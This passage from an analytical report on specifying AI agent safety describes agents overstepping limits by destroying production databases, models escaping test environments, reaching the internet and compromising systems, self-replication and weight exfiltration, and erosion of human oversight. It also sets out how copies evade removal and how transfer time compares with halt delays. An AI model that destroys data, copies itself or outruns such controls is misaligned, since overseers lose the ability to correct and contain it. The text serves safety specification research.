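On 25 April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, published an account of an agent that had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many readers blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Nobody can review an action and intervene in nine seconds, so the sequence had practically no intermediate state in which a person could have stopped it. An account from the first days of such a loss cannot establish whether it is permanent, because a copy may still turn up, but that would be too late for customers who needed their data that weekend.

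Three months later an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data. The event was absorbing for some records but not for others, which a single "database lost" variable cannot express. The modeller can mark the loss of any record as bad, which is very strict, or count the unrecoverable records and limit their number. The second option treats a sudden harm as a damage limit, with a counter that jumps by thousands in a single step.

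The same command would have been routine in a test database, so the state also has to include which database the agent is connected to.

Tom's Hardware reported that the backup of the finished television season had also failed and that the edit would have to be redone. The edited version is permanently lost, but editors can cut the season again. They have to repeat months of work, though, and the broadcast was only weeks away. The event was therefore reversible if the condition is a finished season eventually, but absorbing if the condition is a finished season by the air date.

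The database and the season were each lost because the agent's action and the backup both went wrong. News reports favour such double failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often backups work. They do suggest a better boundary for the bad set, however. A checker can mark as bad any state in which an agent is about to overwrite production data without a confirmed, separate copy, and it can check this condition before the damage happens. Waghmare and Sufi use a rule of this type, under which an action counts as restorable only if the system confirms beforehand that it has saved the prior state. Otherwise, the action goes back to its stricter class. When they made saving impossible, their program withheld the edit every time.

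Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US central banking system, make a more general argument for prevention in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They prove that without prevention, no amount of detection or reversal can meet a specification that limits the tail of irreversible harm. In a continuous-time version of their model, the probability of eventual disaster depends only on the hazard of the irreversible event, so it is the same for every way of monitoring and intervening while the system runs.

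The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This holds for the PocketOS incident, which took nine seconds, but not for a purge queued until the evening, which an administrator may cancel. The claim that reversal cannot help against irreversible harm is nearly true by definition. Whether harm is irreversible depends on the means available, so the theorem no longer covers most deletions once an organisation has a good backup. It still applies to harms that remain irreversible, such as leaks or deletions that also reach the backup.

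### Whether anyone can recall a copied model

Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to computers outside its developer's control. It looks like a clear case of an absorbing state, since the developer cannot take back the copied weights.

Self-replication is distinct from self-exfiltration. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself, including weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. An agent could do this on machines that belong to the developer, which would not be exfiltration. Exfiltration can also happen without self-replication, for example when the weights end up on a stranger's disk and nobody runs them.

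In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that three open-weight models could each set up working copies of themselves on other test machines, and that those copies could make further copies. Anyone can download these three models, so the test could not show a developer losing control of secret weights. It does show that a system that spreads this way "cannot be contained at a single point", because people would have to disable every copy.

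The chance of finding every copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If there are 20 copies and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and they would have no way to know that they had.

The case against calling the state absorbing starts from what a copy needs. A large model runs only on expensive hardware, which someone owns, pays for and can switch off. A running copy uses electricity and network capacity, so its host may notice it. A copy that nobody runs does nothing at all. Copies can therefore die out, and a simple model shows when. Suppose each copy makes new ones at an average rate λ, and people remove each copy at an average rate μ, greater than zero. If λ is no larger than μ, the copies die out with probability 1. If λ is larger, the descendants of n copies all die out with probability

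(μ/λ)ⁿ

If each copy makes an average of two new ones a month and survives for an average of one month, a single copy's line dies out with probability 1/2. Starting from three copies, all the lines die out with probability 1/8, so the probability of non-recovery is 7/8. In reality, the rates would change, because investigators would work faster once they knew about the problem and copies would run short of hardware. But the model shows that whether self-exfiltration is an absorbing state depends on whether people can remove copies faster than new ones appear.

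An exfiltrated copy can still lead to harm if it sits idle. An idle file does not multiply, but nobody is likely to notice it, and a person can find it and run it years later. The developer has no control over the copy for as long as the file exists.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, raises a different objection, that copying an agent's weights need not count as an "escape" by the agent. An agent may consist of more than its weights, so a copy could be a separate agent, and if the original's goals concern only itself, the copy's success would not matter to it. However, the paper also cites shutdown tests which suggest that some models do extend self-interested concern to their copies. If the objection is right, systems may be less likely to try to copy themselves. But whether the resulting state is absorbing depends on whether the developer can delete the copy afterwards,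 and the objection does not affect that.

A better reason for caution is that control always belongs to a particular party. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that one group may have lost control while another in the same situation still has it, and that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A developer whose weights are on a university's server has lost control of them, but the university can still erase the disk. This harm is irreversible if the named party is the developer acting alone, but it may be reversible if the party is the developer together with hosts, courts and police.

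### Which event to mark as bad

A specification could define self-exfiltration as the first unauthorised contact with an outside computer, a completed copy of the weights, or a copy that sustains itself without help. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence on unauthorised contact.

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access, and according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, an account of the company's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's argument that training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live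 internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first part of that assumption failed, but the monitors detected the access, according to EconoTimes.

The company treated the contact as proof that its safety argument no longer applied, not as a catastrophe. It stopped, repaired the gap and started again. That response would make no sense if contact were an absorbing bad state, because there would be nothing left to protect.

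A rule that outside contact must never happen also has a practical problem. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped testing environments. If even a few of them involved outside contact, the rule has already failed and can't be used to compare a better system with a worse one. The rule also treats very different events alike. In the September incident, the known contact was with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July, OpenAI models under test compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Such a compromise is harmful whether or not any weights are exfiltrated, so it needs a separate bad state.

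At the other extreme, a self-sustaining copy is closest to what people fear, but nobody can observe it reliably, because it runs on machines the developer does not control and its success may become clear only after months. A run judged over 1,000 steps could end with a complete copy on a stranger's server and still count as safe, as does a run that ends in Purge pending. Whether a run meets the specification would also depend on how quickly other people can remove copies, which has nothing to do with how well the developer has secured the agent.

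The completed copy is the best choice of bad state for self-exfiltration, because the copy remains even if the developer then switches off the original. Before that point, the developer can cut off the transfer and leave only a fragment on the outside machine. The certificate by Baheri and Wei assumes that halting always ends an episode safely, which for self-exfiltration is true only until the copy is complete. The assumption fails earlier if a separate program carries out the transfer and keeps running after the model stops. In that case, the developer's halt must stop that program too. Otherwise, the point of no return is the start of the transfer.

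The time available to stop a model from being copied out depends on the size of its file. A model with 122 billion parameters, like the largest in the Palisade test, takes up about 244 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 33 minutes. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said publicly in November that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Less than 2% of the file would get through in that time, but someone or something has to give the order first. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described an August rule under which an unresolved alert halts the process after 30 minutes, when 92% of the file would already have left. The delay before anyone decides to halt the model therefore matters far more than the delay in carrying out the decision.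 OpenAI now also pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet.

An invented example shows how the choice of event changes both its rate and the number of runs needed to test for it. Suppose 1% of runs make an unauthorised contact, 2% of those contacts lead to a completed copy, and people fail to eliminate half of the completed copies. The last column gives roughly how many runs, all without the event, a tester would need to show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below the assumed rate.

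| Event | Chance per run | Chance over 1,000 runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contact | 1% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| Completed copy | 0.02% | 18% | 15,000 |
| Copy that nobody eliminates | 0.01% | 9.5% | 30,000 |

Contact is the wrong event to call a catastrophe, but it is worth counting because it is by far the easiest to measure. A tester can estimate the contact rate from a few hundred runs and multiply it by the chance that a contact leads to a copy. The result is unreliable because nobody has good data on that chance, which may rise sharply as models improve. If a developer assumes the chance is 2% and it is actually 20%, the risk is ten times the developer's estimate at the same contact rate.

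Open-weight models are widely copied from the day of release, so a completed copy cannot be the bad state for them. The bad state would have to be a copy that runs with nobody responsible for it. That is harder to observe, and no developer alone can guarantee that it never happens.

Current evaluations measure different points along this path. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests whether agents create a complete, working replica, first while they manage the load on a set of servers, and then while an automatic process regularly scales down running services. The second scenario gives some idea of how agents respond to the threat of removal, but that threat comes from an automatic process that frees up resources, not from people looking for copies. The Palisade test also measured how many times in succession a copy could make another. Neither test gives a value for μ, the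 rate at which people would find and remove copies outside the test, so neither can show that a completed copy would last.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development as well. Reaching a threshold means that a catastrophe has become possible, not that one has occurred. The thresholds determine when OpenAI starts excluding bad states, but they don't define those states.

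OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that its definitions of catastrophic risk may differ from those in the Preparedness Framework, partly because one document serves legal requirements and the other serves the company's evolving practice. A model could therefore be acceptable under one definition but not the other, so anyone trying to prove it safe would have to specify which document's definition they were using.

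After the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although the company calls that an aspiration for now. Such an argument needs a defined bad state and, in this case, a list of the conditions that keep the agent away from it, including "no live internet access". If that condition fails, the developer should stop, even if no weights have been exfiltrated, because the safety argument depended on it.

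## Resource drain and erosion of oversight as accumulating damage

A condition such as "no live internet access" is either met or not, so a developer knows when to stop. Slow harms, such as daily waste or supervision that weakens over months, have no such clear stopping point. To limit them, a modeller has to specify what accumulates, in what unit, and how to measure it.

| What adds up | Unit | How to measure it | Does it recover? | Natural limit |
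|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted money | Dollars | Bills and usage records | Through income | Bankruptcy |
| Computing time taken from other work | GPU-hours | Logs of who used which machine | Capacity does, lost time doesn't | Total capacity |
| Work that nobody has checked | Changes, or lines of code | Review records | If someone checks it later | All of the work |
| Lost ability to find faults | Percentage points | Tests without AI help | With practice, perhaps partly | Finding no faults at all |
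| Lost human influence over society | None agreed | Stand-ins, such as wages as a share of output | Less easily as more is lost | No influence |

A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour.

### Money and computing time

A counter works better for money than for anything else in the table. Losses add up to the same total in any order, they appear in the provider's usage records, and the limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The organisation is bankrupt once it has spent its reserve and can't borrow any more. Income can refill the reserve, but only if it arrives in time to pay the bills.

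These properties allow a simple rule for limiting losses. In the running example, the organisation can stop the agent as soon as recorded losses reach 120 units. Each step adds at most one unit of loss, so the total never exceeds the limit, and only about 2% of runs end early. The rule fails if losses continue after the agent stops, as with a rented server that nobody switches off.

A loss is harder to recognise than to add up, because large sums can build up with everyone's approval. The agent that used $1,000 of tokens in a weekend surprised its owner, but approved spending can grow much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company set no limit on tokens. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer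 on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856. For 500 developers, monthly spending would rise from $21,000 to $428,000. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The company had chosen to allow this spending, and nothing in the study suggests that the agents exceeded their instructions. A bill records only what an organisation spent, so someone still has to decide how much of that was damage. Spending rose twentyfold over nine months, an average of about 40% a month, so an alarm set to go off when spending doubles within a month might never have gone off.

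Computing time adds up too, but unused hours can't be saved for later, so the natural limit is on the rate of use. Suppose an organisation's 100 GPUs provide 2,400 GPU-hours a day, and a stray agent takes 600 of them. A job that needs 20,000 GPU-hours then takes eleven days instead of just over eight. Stopping the agent restores the capacity immediately, but the organisation has still lost nearly three days.

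A large amount of computing time can also be lost at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic filter blocked the commands. A running count of damage can include such a sudden loss if someone can estimate the GPU-hours involved.

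### Charging each action against a reserve

If a loss will appear only after an action, the organisation has to set money aside beforehand. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and charges risky actions against a reserve, much as an insurer holds capital against its policies. To set the charge, the program estimates how much more an action could lose than a fixed safe alternative, such as drafting a payment for a person to approve, and adds a margin for error. If the remaining reserve covers the charge, the program deducts it and issues a permit for that one action. Otherwise, it substitutes the safe alternative or requires the agent to ask a person. Just before the action runs, the program checks that the situation hasn't changed since it calculated the charge.

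With B₀ for the initial reserve and c̄ₛ for the charge at step s, the reserve left after t actions is

Bₜ = B₀ − (c̄₁ + … + c̄ₜ)

Suppose each action's loss exceeds its charge with probability at most αₛ, and these probabilities add up to at most α. Then the chance that any action at all exceeds its charge is at most α, which gives

Pr(total losses ≤ total charges at every step) ≥ 1 − α

The program never charges more than B₀ altogether, so the losses stay within the reserve with at least that probability.

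The guarantee requires a lot of caution. In the running example, suppose α is 5%, shared equally over the 1,000 steps, so that the waste at each step may exceed its charge with probability 0.00005. A step has a 10% chance of losing a unit, so the program has to charge a full unit every time. A reserve of 120 units runs out after 120 steps, when the agent has lost only about 12. Chen accepts this, and uses the gap between charges and losses to set later charges instead of refunding it at once. Where losses show immediately, stopping at a recorded total lets the agent run far longer on the same reserve. An advance charge makes more sense for refunds, contracts and other commitments that the agent can't withdraw.

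Under the scheme, an agent that splits one refund into five smaller ones does not get five separate budgets, and two agents that share a reserve cannot both spend the same remainder. But adding a record or making a payment below a fixed cap does not reduce the reserve, and reading draws on a separate budget. An agent can therefore waste money through many small, unrelated payments below the cap without the reserve ever shrinking. An organisation worried about slow waste should set the cap at zero.

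Chen tried the scheme on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded runs from a retail and an airline benchmark. The reserve needed to release half of an agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a budget that suits one kind of work may be useless for another. Three language models then worked on a live database through the program. At a low budget the program refuses most actions it has to assign a charge to, which makes it less impressive that no model caused a loss there. The models differed in how often they kept proposing actions after a refusal. The guarantee depends on losses staying within their charges, and Chen leaves a full test of that to later work.

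### When people stop checking

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) repeats a distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. The system may follow every instruction in the passive case, and a checker that watches only the system would then find nothing wrong.

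In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and includes only sudden loss of control among the risks that leading developers typically assess.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how Claude Code users with different amounts of experience supervise the agent. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve each step, but watch the work and intervene when necessary.

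If that is right, the rise in automatic approval isn't erosion. But interruptions are an ambiguous measure of oversight. Of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic sampled, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. Users who no longer approve each step also have more occasions to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

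Among agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, where one would hope for more supervision. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

Giving up step-by-step approval may matter less than it seems, because people are bad at it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to act, though they reject 39% of its plans. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

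Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to make automatic checking the default, and the testers were not risking their own code, so the low overall rate may be too pessimistic. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Part of the decline could still reflect who was being tested, because people who quickly click through requests reach the fiftieth sooner. The new default also makes the older measure unreliable, because since August 2026 a session that runs without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to run it that way.

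### Whether skill declines

A person who checks the work has to be able to recognise a fault, and some doctors now use AI to help them do this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it only on certain dates. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage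 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The association remained after statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study cannot establish the cause. The number of examinations almost doubled in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The fall was largest at centres that had started with the highest rates, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was still a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Lost skill could explain this, but so could a change in patients or workload that made adenomas harder to find with or without AI.

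In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the change from the first phase to the last was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

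This is better evidence than the Polish study, because the doctors worked without AI throughout the last phase and were observed for much longer. It doesn't exclude a moderate loss of skill, though, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two results may even be compatible. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of every size and found no change in the number of advanced ones, so doctors may have become worse only at finding small growths. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors that also gives little support to a general decline. Without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

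### Code that nobody reads

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

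Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives roughly the following for every 1,000 pull requests at the start:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any other person | 110 | 990 |

So people were checking more than ever, but the amount of unchecked work still rose ninefold. Whether oversight eroded depends on which of these matters. For an organisation whose main risk is a single bad change, the last row is the relevant one. Unreviewed code also accumulates, because it stays in the product until someone reads, replaces or deletes it. A count of unreviewed lines would therefore be a reasonable measure.

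Less review did not lead to more visible failures. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. These results are weaker evidence that oversight is intact, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and faults that take a year to cause trouble would not show up.

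Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that had no traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. Among contributors whom the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is low.

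Supervision can also become more selective without becoming worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are dangerous. A team that reviews 89% at random will miss about two of them, while a team that reviews 68% but chooses well enough to include 19 of the 20 will miss one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to decide between pull requests. The survey doesn't establish that they choose well. If the AI that ranks the changes tends to miss the same problems as the AI that wrote them, it could rank the dangerous ones last.

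### Why oversight is hard to add up

People stop a dangerous action only if someone looks at it, recognises the danger and can still intervene. If the chances of these steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each given that the previous step has happened, the chance of stopping the action is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. Because the chances multiply, it can be badly misleading to score oversight by subtracting something for every lapse and setting a minimum total. A team with values of 1, 1 and 0 has a total of 2 and stops nothing, while a team with 0.6 for each step has a total of 1.8 and stops about 22% of dangerous actions.

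The parts of oversight also recover at different speeds, if at all. A break may restore attention within an hour, while a reviewer who has lost skill may need months of practice. Experienced staff who have left may never come back. A formula with a single recovery rate, like the one for clutter on a shared disk, cannot describe these differences.

The order of events also matters, which a simple sum of losses doesn't capture. Anthropic's testers were more than three times as likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 requests. Order matters for larger changes too. An organisation that lets its experienced reviewers go keeps some of their knowledge only if it trains new reviewers first, because afterwards nobody is left to do the training.

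A modeller can put all of this into the state. Four indicators with five levels each would multiply the 20 states of the running example by 625, and a laptop can easily handle the resulting 12,500. The probabilities are harder to set, because the modeller would need to know how much a month of automatic approval lowers a reviewer's skill, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether there is any such effect.

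### One number or several

A single number makes it easy to set a limit and see when someone has crossed it, but a gain in one respect can hide a loss in another. The company in He and colleagues' study measured its success by merged pull requests, and that count did not reflect the fact that people were reviewing a smaller share of the code.

Medicine has a more worrying example. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, reexamines the three-year study of 53 doctors. The overall detection rate was higher with AI, but doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without it, and they found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients to the two groups at random, so the group without AI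 may simply have contained more people with cancer. Even so, the overall rate alone would not have revealed the difference.

The alternative is to set a separate limit for each of several indicators, such as the share of changes that people review, the share they comment on, and how often they find faults without help. A good result on one then cannot offset a bad result on another, but false alarms become more common. If five independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. The indicators can also conflict. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, and these indicators alone are not enough to tell whether their oversight is better or worse.

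A planted fault, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test, avoids much of this difficulty. People stop a planted fault only if they look, recognise it and intervene, so the share they stop reflects all three steps. Reliably detecting a fall in that share from 90% to 85% takes about 680 planted faults in each period. The measure also covers only the dangers that someone thought of planting, and reviewers may learn to spot the tests. An organisation that can track only one measure of oversight should probably choose this one. If the share falls, the organisation can then use review rates and tests of unaided skill to find out why.

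### Gradual disempowerment

Passive loss of control could also happen to a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power and no single event is decisive.

They start from the claim that these systems serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and states need human work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms earn their money largely by serving people who work for a living.

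If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike no longer stops production, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Where the systems already reward results that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. A decline in one system can also spread to the others, because companies can turn economic power into political influence and then use that influence to gain more economic power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to meet their basic needs. In a milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions. This could happen during rapid economic growth, so growth figures would not show the loss.

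One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this was because people remained necessary. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to other work, but AI may compete with them at nearly all mental work. This reply depends on a forecast that people can check as events unfold. Labour's share of US output has been stable for over a century, and a lasting fall would be an early sign that the forecast is coming true.

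Another objection is that people would notice the decline and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the decline would also weaken people's means of resisting it. Companies that profit from replacing people would use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion, and those that held back would lose out to competitors that did not. This shows that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Governments have restrained profitable industries before, such as tobacco. The argument is strongest when a country fears falling behind its rivals, because that makes restraint harder.

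Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. They do little paid work, yet they vote, own a lot and have considerable political influence. A defender could reply that their states still depend on other people's work. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' labour, but Norway also still needs its workers. No existing state can function with hardly any workers, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one could. The claim that influence depends on being needed is therefore the weakest part of the argument, though it would be unwise to count on it being false.

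If Kulveit and colleagues are right, recovery becomes harder as people lose more influence, because they need influence to regain it. The decline could therefore become "effectively irreversible" even if people could have reversed each step when it happened. By contrast, a program that cleans a shared disk works just as well when the disk is cluttered.

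## Harms that combine both forms

Gradual disempowerment would be slow, but people might eventually be unable to reverse it. It doesn't fit the simple contrast between sudden, irreversible catastrophe and slow, repairable damage, because that contrast conflates whether a harm can be undone with whether it happens in one step or many.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | An agent deletes a database that has a tested backup | An agent deletes the only copy of the records |
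| In many steps | An agent clutters a shared disk that a program cleans | An agent leaks private records one at a time |

Whether a harm can be undone depends on who would have to undo it and by when, as with the clinic's tapes. A harm counts as having many steps only if someone could stop it partway. Wiping the PocketOS database took a great many small changes to a disk, but the loss counts as one step because it was over in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) likewise treats single events and patterns over time as different but compatible ways to examine a risk.

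The leaked records are the hardest of the four to specify. Suppose an agent at a clinic with 10,000 patients occasionally sends one patient's record to the wrong person. If the specification marks any leak as a bad state, the run fails at the first leak, and the specification then doesn't distinguish an agent that stops there from one that leaks the other 9,999 records. If it sets a damage limit of 50 leaks a year instead, the agent could expose 1,000 patients over 20 years without exceeding the limit. A yearly limit makes sense for wasted money, which next year's income can replace, but nothing can make a leaked record private again. When damage can't be undone, the specification should count the total since the agent started, without resetting it each year.

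### Total irreversible damage

A learning agent's goal can also take either form. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent, which asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, tries to maximise the survival product. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, set a sum beside that product. Let μₜ be the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, and μₜᵐ the chance if the mentor's action were taken instead. The agent's regret is the average over runs of one of these:

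product form: ln(μ₁ᵐ · … · μ_Tᵐ) − ln(μ₁ · … · μ_T)

sum form: (μ₁ᵐ + … + μ_Tᵐ) − (μ₁ + … + μ_T)

In their interpretation, the sum measures how much irreversible damage the agent does altogether, while the product measures how likely it is to avoid catastrophe entirely. In the clinic, if the mentor never leaks anything and the agent has a 0.01% chance of leaking a record at each step, then over 100,000 steps at least one leak is practically certain, and the expected number is 10. Over a million steps, the probability of at least one leak barely rises, but the expected number is 100.

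The same algorithm keeps both kinds of regret low. The agent never observes its chances of catastrophe, so its behaviour cannot depend on which measure people use to judge it. The proof limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's action and how much regret each departure can cause, then multiplies the two limits. The bound for the product form is larger by a factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest chance of survival that any action could leave. If that chance is 1%, the bound is 100 times larger.

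Both forms miss some harm, however, because they evaluate the mentor's actions in situations the agent has created. If the agent's leaks help criminals impersonate the clinic's staff, every later action becomes riskier, including the mentor's. The added risk then appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels out. For their main result, on MDPs, Plaut and colleagues do compare the agent's run with the separate run the mentor would have had. But there they require only that the average shortfall in reward per step go to zero.

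### When damage raises the hazard

In a mixed model, accumulated damage raises the hazard of an absorbing catastrophe. The simplest version is linear. With Dₜ for the damage so far, h₀ for the hazard when there is no damage, and m for the amount of damage that doubles it,

hₜ = h₀ · (1 + Dₜ/m)

In the running example, h₀ is 0.0001 and m can be set at 10 units. Wasted resources could plausibly make losing the records more likely, for instance if an organisation short of money stops paying for a second backup. The linear form and the value of 10 are invented.

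Suppose damage rises steadily by 0.1 units per step. By the last of the 1,000 steps, the hazard is about 0.0011, eleven times its starting value. Adding up the hazards gives

h₀ · T + h₀ · 0.1 · T²/(2m) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

The survival probability is about e^(−0.6), so the chance of catastrophe is about 45%, compared with 9.5% when the hazard is constant. The result is almost the same if the losses come at random, as in the original example, instead of steadily.

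The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so long runs are much more dangerous than short ones. The chance of catastrophe is 16% in the first 500 steps and, if the organisation survives those, 35% in the next 500. Over 2,000 steps it is 89%. Someone who tests the agent in runs of 100 steps, each starting with no damage, will see a catastrophe in 1.5% of them. The total risk over ten such runs is 14%, compared with 45% for one run of 1,000 steps.

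The damage limit of 120 units offers little protection here. Fewer than 2% of runs exceed it, so nearly all the catastrophes happen in runs that stay within the limit. A checker can still calculate the risk with the counter states described earlier. If the unrecoverable act and a loss of more than 120 units both count as bad, the reach probability is about 46%.

If an organisation halves h₀, the chance of catastrophe falls from 45% to 26%. Halving the rate of waste instead reduces it to about 30%, and halving both reduces it to 16%. Repair also lowers the risk. If it removes 1% of the damage per step, as with the clutter on the shared disk, the damage levels off near 10 units and the chance of catastrophe is 17%.

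Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention assumes that nothing done while a system runs can change the hazard of an irreversible disaster. In a mixed model, however, cleaning up damage during the run lowers that hazard.

### Shock models

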